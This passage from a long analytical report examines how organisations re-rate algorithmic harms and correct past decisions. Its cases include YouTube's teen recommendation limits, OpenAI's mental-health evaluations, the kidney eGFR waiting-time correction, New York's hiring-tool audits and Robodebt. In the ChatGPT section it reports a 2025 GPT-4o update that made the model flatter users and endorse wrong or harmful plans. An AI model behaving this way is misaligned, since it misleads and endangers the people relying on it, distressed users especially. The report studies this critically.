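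The shop can answer much of the objection by telling customers about the penalty and letting adults turn it off. It should be more careful about setting a different penalty for each customer. A larger penalty for people with diabetes would give more protection to those who need it most, but the shop would have to infer or record who has the disease. Some customers with diabetes also need sugar quickly when their blood glucose falls too low.

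### Substitution

Customers who stop buying cola may buy another sugary drink instead. Suppose the retuned recommender prevents 4,000 cola sales a month, which removes 140 kg of sugar. If half of those customers buy a fruit juice with 25 g of sugar instead, they add back 50 kg, and the net reduction is 90 kg. Some of the others may buy cola from another shop, and the first shop's records won't include those purchases.

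The shop should therefore measure the sugar in the whole basket and not only in the drinks it has demoted. It may also have to apply the penalty to sweets, juice and desserts. If the penalty depends on sugar per serving, a supplier can lower the penalty by printing a smaller serving size on the same bottle, so the shop should base it on the sugar per 100 ml or in the whole container.

### YouTube's limits for teenagers

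In November 2023, YouTube announced that it was limiting repeated recommendations of some videos to teenagers in the United States, though teenagers can still watch them. The limits cover videos that compare physical features and idealise some types, videos that idealise particular fitness levels or body weights, and videos of intimidation or fights without physical contact. A committee of outside experts had advised the company that teenagers are more likely than adults to form negative beliefs about themselves after seeing repeated messages about ideal standards.

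Limiting repeated recommendations fits this kind of harm because a content rule applies to one video at a time, and YouTube considers a single video of this kind potentially innocuous. Only the recommender determines how many a teenager sees in a row. YouTube's *Building content recommendations to meet the unique needs of teens and tweens* explains that the limits also apply to children under 13. At the same time, YouTube made its break reminders more prominent, with a default of one every 60 minutes for viewers under 18, and enlarged the panels that direct people to crisis helplines.

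YouTube later extended the limits to Europe in September 2024, according to Euronews (2024). None of these announcements includes results. The company could have published how many body-ideal videos teenagers saw in a row before and after the change, but it has not even said how many it now allows.

The closest outside evidence is *YouTube's Anorexia Algorithm* (2024), from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. CCDH researchers created an account for an imaginary 13-year-old girl. They made 100 searches for terms connected with eating disorders and recorded the top ten videos that YouTube suggested next, as CBS News reports. They judged 344 of the 1,000 recommendations to be harmful, and 638 to be about eating disorders or problematic weight loss.

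When CCDH repeated the exercise in 2026, the harmful share had fallen from one in three to one in nine, according to Gutelle (2026), in *YouTube has limited eating disorder videos, but there’s more work to do*. CCDH's *What I Wish I’d Never Seen* gives the same figure and names the new report *Up Next*. In the British part of the test, about 10% of 100 recommendations were harmful, down from 25% in 2024, according to Eastern Eye's *A year after UK online safety rules, YouTube still recommends eating disorder*. If the earlier British figure also came from 100 recommendations, the fall is 2.8 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers obtained the 100 British recommendations in 2026 after watching only ten videos, and recommendations that follow the same video tend to be similar, so the evidence is weaker than a fall of 2.8 standard errors would normally be.

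It is much less clear that YouTube's limits caused the fall. The first test took place about a year after the limits began in the United States, so it doesn't show what teenagers saw beforehand. Also, CCDH counted eating disorder videos, many of which YouTube already prohibited, rather than the milder body-ideal videos that the limits cover. MLex's *YouTube has fewer eating disorder recommendations after regulation, group says* (2026) points to another possible cause, the enforcement of online safety laws in the EU and the UK. The UK's duties to protect children took effect in July 2025, between the two tests.

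The tests are better evidence of what remains to be fixed. Gutelle reports that YouTube now shows crisis panels for several search terms associated with eating disorders, but that dozens of harmful videos still lacked one. In the British test, none of the harmful videos triggered a panel. Google, which owns YouTube, said it had removed the videos that CCDH identified, but removing them does not change the recommender.

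### ChatGPT and users in distress

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them even when they were wrong or described harmful plans. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. It explained that training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signals that limited flattery. The food recommender has much the same fault, since both systems learnt to produce what people approve of at the moment they see it.

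GPT-5 followed in August. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says the new model was less sycophantic and gave over 25% fewer unsatisfactory responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards still needed strengthening in long conversations.

OpenAI made a larger change on 3 October 2025, when it updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 clinicians. The clinicians wrote example answers for training, analysed responses and rated their safety. OpenAI also rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks.

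OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies, such as psychosis, to the standard tests it runs before each release. The tests already covered suicide and self-harm. A company can't find a problem it doesn't test for, so the food shop has to extend its tests in the same way when it adds diabetes to its list of harms.

All the published results are the company's own:

| Measure | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
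|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated fall in undesired responses in real use, compared with GPT-5 in August | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired responses as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Acceptable responses in automated tests, before and after | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |

The automated tests give the most striking results but the weakest evidence. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025), which favours almost any new model. If two equally good models each failed in a different 10% of conversations, the first would score 0% and the second 100% on a test made only of the first model's failures. OpenAI's older model scored above zero, so the test was not this one-sided, but some of the apparent improvement may come from the choice of cases.

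The clinicians' ratings are more convincing because people judged the answers, although OpenAI organised the comparison. These ratings show a smaller gain, even though GPT-4o was, by OpenAI's account, a worse starting point than GPT-5. The clinicians also agreed only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was desirable. The estimates from real use aren't based on deliberately difficult cases, but they depend on OpenAI's software to find the relevant conversations. OpenAI also doesn't publish how often responses failed before the update, so a 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

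The absolute numbers are still large. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With the 800 million weekly users it claimed that month, this is about 1.2 million people.

The update had small side effects. On a test of short factual questions, correct answers fell from 46% to 44% and false ones rose from 49% to 52%. The score for avoiding extremist content fell from 0.933 to 0.925. OpenAI probably made a good trade, but it needed these tests to detect the losses.

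Progress since then has been uneven. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the blogger thezvi saw no improvement in the company's measures for mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm (*GPT 5.5*). In May 2026, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries" in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. These are short notes about warning signs in a user's earlier conversations, which ChatGPT can use when a later request would look harmless by itself. In the company's tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the summaries.

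The notes give the model a new input, but they reduce privacy. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some of them contain mistakes about people in distress.

A later replacement lost part of the improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published on 6 August, reports results from long simulated conversations in which a second program plays a user and adapts to the replies. On self-harm, the share of acceptable messages had risen from 83.9% for the first GPT-5.5 Instant to 96.7% after its June update. For the new GPT-5.6 Sol it was 90.1%, so the share of unacceptable messages tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. The new model also made about 60% fewer factual errors, so a company that checked only accuracy would have missed the decline on self-harm.

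OpenAI released the model anyway. It had found no increase in undesired responses in experiments with real users, and it promised to investigate why tests with simulated users gave different results. The simulated users may be unrealistically difficult. But dangerous conversations are so rare in real use that an experiment can easily miss a change in how the model responds to them, so finding no increase is only moderately reassuring.

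### Checking a retuned model

The engineers should first test the retuned model on cases they did not use to retune it. The food shop, for example, could set aside the purchase records of 2,000 customers beforehand. The test should include ordinary cases as well as those that caused the concern, or it will exaggerate the improvement, as OpenAI's tests may have done. It should also cover everything the old model did well, since retuning a model for one purpose can make it worse at another.

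An average improvement can hide a group for whom the new model is worse. Suppose the food shop has 18,000 customers who each buy 4 g of sugar a day in drinks and 2,000 who each buy 20 g. After retuning, total sugar falls by 22% because the larger group buys 40% less, but the smaller group, who are most at risk, buy 10% more.

Results for a group are informative only if they cover enough cases. In August 2026, OpenAI published separate results for users under 18 for the first time. On difficult conversations about eating disorders, the share of acceptable responses rose from 63.5% for the June model to 80.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences between the models in its tests for this age group. The test could have had no more than about 50 independent conversations per model, because with more, a 17-point rise would have been significant.

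After these tests, the organisation can release the new version in stages, for example to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. A small stage can miss rare harms. If the food shop has two million customers and sees no serious incident among the first 20,000, the true rate could still be 3 in 20,000, or 300 of the two million. Staged release also does little to detect harms that develop slowly. The shop can't wait for cases of diabetes, so it has to compare how much sugar customers buy under the new and old versions.

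The organisation also needs a plan for reversing the change that names who can order the reversal and specifies what result would require it. OpenAI could reverse its sycophantic update quickly because the previous version was acceptable. When an organisation changes its judgement of how severe a harm is, the previous version is usually the one it now considers too harmful. If the retuned food recommender fails, the shop should switch to its fixed list of popular products instead of returning to the model that promoted cola.

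### Changes approved in advance

Manufacturers of regulated products may need permission for each change, so a safer threshold for medical software could wait for months while doctors used the old one. The FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes and the agency approves them in advance.

The FDA released final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI in medical devices on 4 December 2024. The latest version is its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that the FDA authorises the planned changes as part of the initial marketing application. A manufacturer that follows its plan doesn't have to submit a new application for each change the plan covers, according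 to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* summarises the three parts of a plan: the planned modifications, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. A manufacturer of software that marks possible lung nodules on X-rays, for example, might ask permission to lower the threshold within a fixed range. It would commit to testing each new threshold on X-rays from several hospitals, and to making the change only if the software found more cancers without exceeding an agreed number of false alarms.

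Any organisation can write a similar plan for its own systems. The food shop's reviewers could let engineers raise the harm figure from 1.5 to as much as 3 cents a gram without another meeting. The engineers would first have to show that total sugar falls on the held-out records and doesn't rise among the heaviest-buying tenth of customers. Each month of delay costs about $6,700 by the earlier figure, so a plan that saves three months is worth about $20,000 a year.

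A plan permits a change but doesn't require anyone to make it. A manufacturer could have an approved, safer threshold and never use it because false alarms annoy its customers. An organisation that writes its own plan can add that requirement by specifying what evidence makes a change mandatory, such as an official finding that raises the estimated harm.

A plan for changing the model can also cover only the harms that people recognise when they write it. Suppose the food shop had written a plan at launch, when it thought the worst outcome was an unwanted suggestion. The plan would probably have allowed any change that made customers more likely to buy what they saw. Each new version could have passed the plan's tests and sold more cola than the last. When a re-review changes the severity rating, the reviewers should therefore suspend the old plan until they have checked which changes it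 allows and what its tests measure.

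## Correcting decisions made under the old rating

Retuning a model changes only its future decisions. If a lender lowers its threshold in June, the people it approved in May might still owe money they can't repay. The lender can leave those decisions standing, reopen them for people who ask, or search its records and correct every case it finds.

### Choosing how far to go back

Leaving old decisions alone is reasonable when their effects are trivial or over. The food shop, for example, doesn't need to apologise for a drink it recommended last year if the customer ignored the recommendation. Leaving a decision alone is much harder to defend when its effects continue. A debt, a fraud marker or a late place in a queue keeps affecting the person, so an organisation that leaves it in place is still acting on a judgement it no longer holds.

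Reopening cases on request costs less than a full search, but it helps only people who know their decision may have been wrong. Suppose a department wrongly stopped benefits for 10,000 people. If its letters reach 8,000 of them and a quarter of those apply, the department will correct 2,000 cases. The people who apply will probably be those with the most time, the best records or a lawyer.

In a full search, the organisation does the work of finding wrong decisions, as with Australia's repayments after its Robodebt welfare scheme. This can be expensive when few decisions are wrong. If checking a file costs $150 and one file in 20 contains a mistake, each mistake costs $3,000 to find on average. That is worthwhile if someone lost a $10,000 benefit. If the mistake was a $50 overcharge, the organisation would spend less by paying everyone $50 without checking.

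What an organisation should correct also depends on why the rating changed. If the old rating rested on a factual mistake, the people it harmed already had a good complaint on the day of the decision. If only norms have changed, the organisation followed a standard that most people accepted at the time, so it has a better case for correcting only the effects that continue. When American doctors stopped using race to estimate kidney function, both the evidence and the norms had changed, and many effects of the old estimates were continuing.

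### Why kidney equations included race

Kidneys filter creatinine, a waste product of the muscles, out of the blood. Measuring the filtration rate directly is slow and awkward, so laboratories calculate an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) from the creatinine level, age and sex. In the United States, patients can start collecting waiting time for a deceased donor's kidney once their eGFR falls to 20 millilitres a minute or they begin dialysis. More waiting time gives them higher priority.

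The older equations also included race. According to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*, the MDRD equation, first published in 1999, raised a Black patient's estimate by about 21%, and the 2009 CKD-EPI equation raised it by about 16%. A higher estimate suggests healthier kidneys, so Black patients reached an estimate of 20 later than other patients with the same blood test results.

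The adjustment was made because Black participants in the original research had higher creatinine on average than white participants with the same measured filtration rate, which the researchers attributed to greater muscle mass. *The Glomerular Filtration Rate* notes that including race made both equations more accurate, and that critics of removing it expected estimates to become too low. An estimate that is too low can also do harm, because a doctor may withhold a drug from a patient whose kidneys seem too weak to clear it.

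But the evidence for the adjustment was thin. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* reports that only 187 of the 1,628 people in the MDRD study were Black, and that staff assigned race without explicit criteria, probably by looking at skin colour. The adjustment may not suit other countries either. *No Race-Ethnicity Adjustment in CKD-EPI Equations Is Required*, a small study of 100 Brazilians, 61 of them African Brazilian, found no need for it.

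Norms changed as well. Critics objected that race is a social category and that the adjustment made it harder for Black patients to get specialist care. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) describes growing pressure by 2020 to abandon race-based calculators, and a dispute in which each side called the other unscientific. That year, two professional bodies set up a task force. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, accuracy was only one of its six criteria, which also included the consequences for care and how well each option served patients. In 2021 the task force recommended a new CKD-EPI equation without race.

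### Errors of the old and new equations

The task force relied mainly on a study by Inker and colleagues, who compared each equation with measured filtration rates. These were the median errors, in millilitres a minute:

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race factor | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the race factor removed | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
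| 2021 | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

For Black patients, the 2021 equation replaces an estimate that is too high with one that is too low by almost the same amount. For everyone else it is less accurate than before, so accuracy alone can't justify the change. A better argument is that the two errors do different harm. When a Black patient's kidneys are failing, an estimate that is too high delays a transplant, while one that is too low brings the referral forward. The lender used the same kind of reasoning when it lowered its threshold after deciding that a miss was worse than it had thought.

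Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues for keeping the old equation. He cites a projection that 5.51 million non-Black adults would no longer count as having chronic kidney disease under the new one. This is a real drawback of the new equation, since some of them may miss treatment they need.

A second blood marker, cystatin C, makes the choice less stark. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer* reports that equations using both markers without race are more accurate and have smaller differences between Black and other patients. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* found that two-marker equations as a whole had an average error of 1.8 in both groups, though its figure for Black participants was much less certain.

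### One patient under each equation

For a man with creatinine above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the two CKD-EPI equations are:

2009: eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

2021: eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

Consider an imaginary Black man who turned 51 in January 2018 and had a blood test every six months:

| Test | Age | Creatinine | 2009, with race factor | 2009, factor removed | 2021 |
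|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | 50 | 3.4 | 23.1 | 19.9 | 21.1 |
| September 2017 | 50 | 3.6 | 21.5 | 18.6 | 19.7 |
| March 2018 | 51 | 3.7 | 20.7 | 17.8 | 19.0 |
| September 2018 | 51 | 3.9 | 19.4 | 16.7 | 17.8 |

He reaches the threshold in September 2018 under the old equation and in September 2017 under the 2021 equation. A white man with the same results would have reached it in March 2017, because laboratories applied the old equation to him without the race factor.

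A correction could give the patient either the date that the best current equation produces or the date that a white patient would have had at the time. The US transplant network accepts either. Under OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025), a hospital can submit an old laboratory report that printed separate values for Black and non-Black patients, or recalculate the estimate with an equation that leaves out race. This man could therefore get back 18 months if his March 2017 report printed both values. His kidney function may have reached 20 somewhat later, since the old equation without the race factor underestimates kidney function in Black patients.

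### How the network restored waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules for sharing donated organs, banned race-based estimates from 27 July 2022. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out that the ban did not apply to Black patients already on the waiting list. Their late starting dates would have kept lowering their priority for years.

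On 5 December 2022 the network's board voted unanimously to backdate affected candidates' waiting time, according to *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* from UNOS, the nonprofit that ran the network under a federal contract. From 5 January 2023, hospitals had a year to tell every kidney candidate about the policy, check the records of all their Black candidates, and apply for the time each affected candidate had lost. They must do the same for new candidates.

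By the end of that year, the network had restored waiting time to 13,528 patients. The median time restored per corrected registration was 1.7 years, and the maximum was 21 years (Howell, 2024, *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report*).

By June 2025, the total had risen to 21,119 people and 51,061 years of waiting time, an average of 2.4 years each. These figures come from a study by Khazanchi and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, summarised in HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026). It found that the policy was associated with an immediate rise of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, followed by a slow decline. Of the people who got time back, 7,484 had received a kidney by the end of the study (AP, *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test*, 2026), though some of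 them would have received one anyway.

### The records a correction needs

The kidney correction needed little information about each person: a dated creatinine result, age, sex and race. The equation is so simple that a hospital could work backwards from the old estimate by dividing it by 1.159, which turns 23.1 into 19.9. Nobody can do this with a model that has hundreds of inputs, so an organisation that may have to correct its decisions should record the inputs as they stood when the decision was made, the model version, the threshold, the result and the action the organisation took. It should keep these records for as long as the decision can still affect the person, and restrict who can see them.

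Deleting sensitive data can make a correction impossible. The network removed race from the equation, but hospitals still need to know each candidate's race to find the people the old equation delayed.

The network could also compare its past decisions with a clear alternative, because it was removing one factor and keeping the threshold at 20. A lender has a harder task. It can run an old application through its new model and find that it should have approved the loan, but it can't know whether the applicant's business would have succeeded. It also can't restore the year she lost, even if it offers her a new decision.

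The network's authority mattered as much as the data. Because the network controlled the waiting list, it could order every hospital to search and change the dates itself. UNOS also gave hospitals a weekly list of the candidates to check, according to its *Implementation notice*. A company that sells credit scores has no such power over the lenders that relied on them.

Even with these advantages, missing records limited the correction. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues studied 274 Black patients whom the national list had flagged. By the time staff reached their cases, nine had died, 26 had left the list and 26 had received a transplant. Of the remaining 213, only 109 got waiting time back, because the hospital couldn't find a qualifying test for the other 104. Some of these patients may have had no test before their kidneys failed, while others may have had one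 at a clinic whose records the hospital couldn't see.

A correction that depends on old tests may most help people who already had good medical care. The researcher Jesse Schold suspects this, and found that the share of candidates who got time back varied between hospitals, according to *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026). The Northwestern study found no significant difference in insurance, education or neighbourhood deprivation between patients who got time back and those who did not, but with only 274 patients from one hospital, it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

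The network could have given people without records a standard credit, such as the median of 1.7 years. This would have helped patients whose test records had disappeared, but also some who had lost no time. Since September 2025 it has instead required hospitals to write down which sources they will search and record what they find for each candidate.

### Harm that nobody can trace to a person

Other medical tools have changed without a similar search for past patients. The American Heart Association, for example, removed race from a calculator of heart disease risk. WHYY's *A biased test kept thousands of Black people from getting a kidney* describes the kidney case as unique in its effort to remedy a past wrong. A heart risk score may influence a doctor's advice or a prescription, but it does not set a patient's place on a waiting list, which could later be corrected.

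The food recommender's decisions are harder still to correct. By the earlier estimate, it adds about 11 cases of diabetes a year among two million customers. About 8,000 of those customers would develop diabetes each year anyway, so the chance that the recommender caused any particular case is about one in 700. Even with perfect records of every recommendation and purchase, the shop could not identify the 11 people.

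The shop can still help its customers as a group. If it values each case at $200,000, as before, the yearly harm is $2.2 million. Dividing that among everyone who develops diabetes would give each person about $275, and most of the money would go to people the recommender did not harm. Spending it on screening and advice for the customers who bought the largest number of recommended drinks would probably do more good. The shop should also tell customers what it has changed and why, since they may want to reconsider habits that the recommendations encouraged.

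### Moving other people down the queue

If restoring a Black candidate's waiting time gets them a deceased donor's kidney sooner, the person who would otherwise have had that kidney waits longer.

In AP's report, L. Ebony Boulware, a doctor who wrote a commentary published with the study, interprets the results as a sign that the policy did not harm patients of other races. The evidence is slightly weaker than this suggests. Black candidates made up 31% of people in the study, so if all the extra transplants had come at the expense of the other 69%, the transplant rate for that group would have fallen by about 2.4 per 1,000 listings. HealthDay reports a rise of 0.6 per 1,000, which was not statistically significant.

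A growing supply of kidneys probably hid some of the correction's downside. US kidney transplants rose from 49,296 in the two years before the July 2022 ban to 54,621 in the two years after it (Li, 2024, *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*). The chance of getting a deceased donor's kidney within a year of listing rose from 20.6% to 21.8% for white candidates and from 23.7% to 26.9% for Black candidates. Without the correction, white candidates' chance might have risen further.

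The candidates who moved down had done nothing wrong, and some may have made plans around their expected wait. But part of their priority came from an equation that delayed other people. If the network had not changed the dates, those people would have continued to bear the whole loss.

This argument supports restoring only what someone lost, and the network's rule may sometimes give back more. Li explains that other candidates who already have a qualifying blood test when they register start collecting waiting time that day, so a white patient whose doctor took a year to refer him gets no credit for that year. A corrected candidate gets credit from the date of the test, as if a doctor had registered them immediately. The rule is still defensible because nobody can know when each Black patient would have registered, and it would be unfair to make patients prove it when the equation created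 the uncertainty.

The problem is easier when the decision involved money, because a lender or a government department can repay people it overcharged without taking anything from its other customers or claimants.

### Whether a duty to correct discourages reviews

An organisation that must correct its past decisions has a reason not to look for mistakes. Suppose a review costs $20,000 and has a 20% chance of finding a wrong rating, which would lead to $1 million in corrections. The duty to correct raises the expected cost of the review from $20,000 to $220,000.

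Telling people about a mistake can also lead to lawsuits. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that Cleveland Holt, a patient from Georgia, sued UNOS after a hospital told him he should have been on the transplant list in 2016 instead of 2019. A cautious lawyer could conclude that UNOS would have been safer if nobody had recalculated his date.

If the organisation avoids the review, the people it harmed bear the $1 million loss instead. The rules therefore have to deal with its incentive not to look. If outsiders would discover only half of such mistakes, an organisation that doesn't look expects to pay for half the loss. Charging it double for mistakes it failed to look for would remove most of the advantage. Regulators could also promise that an organisation that promptly finds and corrects a mistake will pay for the loss but face no further penalty.

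Another solution is to have an outside body decide when an organisation must review its past decisions. In the kidney correction, the network ordered every hospital to do this at once, so none could avoid the correction by failing to review its own decisions. The hospital staff who did the reviews had not designed the equation, so they had less reason to defend it.

Hospitals did object when the network proposed in 2025 that they tell everyone who had joined the list since 4 January 2024 whether they qualified for more time. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) records complaints that a retrospective rule was unfair and would take staff away from other work. The committee responsible decided that patients' understanding of their own position outweighed the burden. It gave hospitals a year to comply and exempted them from writing again to anyone they could show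 they had already told.

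## Whether reviews are carried out, and how they fail

An organisation that expects to pay for old mistakes has a reason to skip the review that would find them. Skipped reviews leave no record, so it is hard to measure how often this happens. The best data come from New York City's yearly bias audits of hiring software and from surveys of American hospitals. These studies measured related practices, such as repeating an audit on time or testing a model on local data, but none measured whether anyone re-rated the severity of a harm.

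### New York City's yearly audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit every year. The audit compares how often the tool selects applicants of each sex and ethnic group. Employers must also tell applicants that they use the tool.

Five months after the law took effect, *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reported that 155 students had searched 391 employers' websites and found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

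The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, so two employers with identical software can have different duties. Someone who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is ignoring the law, has no such tool, or considers its tool exempt. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

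Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, checked whether employers repeated their audits. They spent hundreds of hours collecting 44 audit reports, and found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool, or published a new report that the researchers didn't find. The search also ended in early November 2024, before any audit from the last weeks of 2023 would have been due for renewal. But all these employers had published a first audit, so they were probably more careful than most.

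Some of the 2024 reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the 2023 reports. Others replaced the old report at the same web address, so readers could no longer compare the two. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it.

Missing data also made the results hard to interpret. Suppose a tool selects 80 of 200 women (40%) and 45% of men. The women's rate is 0.89 of the men's, above the ratio of 0.8 below which American regulators generally suspect discrimination. If another 50 applicants didn't state their sex and all of them were women, the women's true rate could be from 32% to 52%, and the ratio from 0.71 to 1.16. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits that gave the number of such applicants, and found that in the worst case 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8.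 If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure would be 28%.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller examined the department's work in December 2025. The department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The department also depended on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

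### Hospitals and their predictive models

According to MedTech Dive, Nong and colleagues (2025) found that 65% of the American hospitals surveyed in 2023 used predictive models, for example to estimate which patients were likely to deteriorate or miss an appointment. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own data.

Using the same survey, Huang, Lyu and colleagues found in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (2025) that the share of these hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. The share that did so for bias rose from 45% to 57%. In 2024, 58% monitored all or most of their models after introducing them. These figures are self-reported, and many hospitals did not respond. The researchers adjusted for lower response rates among small, rural and independent hospitals,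 but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences between hospitals that responded and those that didn't.

These checks can miss severe harm. Suppose a clinic uses a model to predict which patients will miss their appointments, and double-books their slots. The model could pass an accuracy test every year while the patients who do turn up wait for hours, and some of them may be very ill.

The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* gives reasons that Nong's team suggested for weak evaluation, including cost, a lack of technical skill or financial incentive, and a belief that nobody requires it. Hospitals may also underestimate the harm and so skip the evaluation that could correct their estimate. Local evaluation was more common in hospitals that had high profit margins, belonged to a larger group or had built their own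 models.

Hospitals may also know less than before about the models they use. Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. The rise may partly reflect how people filled in the survey, but a hospital that doesn't know who developed a model can't ask the developer what has changed. The number of systems to review is also growing. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the 2024 figure. Hospitals that used any AI had an average of nine uses for it.

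### Governments' own systems

Canadian departments had published 22 impact assessments by August 2024, according to the World Privacy Forum, up from the five that Bitar and colleagues counted. Nearly half came from the immigration department. Departments complete the assessments themselves and don't have to consult the central team that maintains the questionnaire. Benoit Deshaies, who helps run that team, said the assessments had improved over five years and were better when lawyers and subject specialists worked on them with computing staff.

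The count of 22 doesn't show how many systems departments have reassessed. Finding out would require comparing successive versions of each assessment, including their dates and impact levels. Bitar and colleagues also noted that the directive then let departments delay publishing assessments until well into a system's life, and that the Treasury Board Secretariat had not disciplined anyone for breaking the directive.

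US federal agencies had until April 2026 to apply the Office of Management and Budget's safeguards to high-impact AI. They must stop using any system that doesn't comply, unless they have a waiver. Agencies list their systems in public inventories, but they write the entries themselves. An entry recording a completed impact assessment shows that the agency has considered the harm once, possibly years ago.

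New York City's own agencies have a similar weakness. The State Comptroller found that they decide for themselves which AI tools to report and that some risk assessments are voluntary, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

### The warnings about Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme began as a pilot in 2015 and expanded in 2016. The Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported to it with yearly income figures from the tax office. If the two differed, its software could spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculate a debt from the average.

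This method fails for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaged over the year, this is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income during the 13 fortnights when she truthfully reported none. She would then have to prove the software wrong, perhaps with payslips from several years earlier. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year, but at its peak the new system sent about that many notices a week.

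The government claimed about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from more than 430,000 people. A Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It described warnings that began before the launch:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, doubted that averaging was lawful | The proposal that went to the cabinet said no change in the law was needed |
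| From March 2017 | Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt | The government did not appeal and kept using averages for other people |
| April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised the scheme's fairness and its letters, but did not rule on its legality | The departments changed the letters and the website, and continued |
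| June 2017 | A Senate committee recommended putting the scheme on hold | The government kept it running |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm told the Department of Social Services in draft advice that averaging was unlawful | The department never had the advice finalised |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's second-ranking legal officer, advised that an average alone could not establish a debt | In November the government stopped relying on averages alone |

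The government had a financial reason to continue, because its 2015 budget had promised savings of A$1.7 billion over five years from its wider plan to tighten welfare checks. Those who received the warnings could also avoid treating them as a decision about the whole scheme. Each of Carney's rulings concerned one person, the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, and no higher court considered his reasoning because the government did not appeal. The Ombudsman was independent, but the Royal Commission found that the departments had misled its office about the scheme's legal basis.

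Lawsuits finally forced the government to address whether the debts were lawful. When Madeleine Masterton challenged hers in the Federal Court in 2019, the department cancelled it, which removed much of the reason for a trial. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, continued her case, and in November, 32 months after Carney's first ruling, the government conceded that her debt was unlawful.

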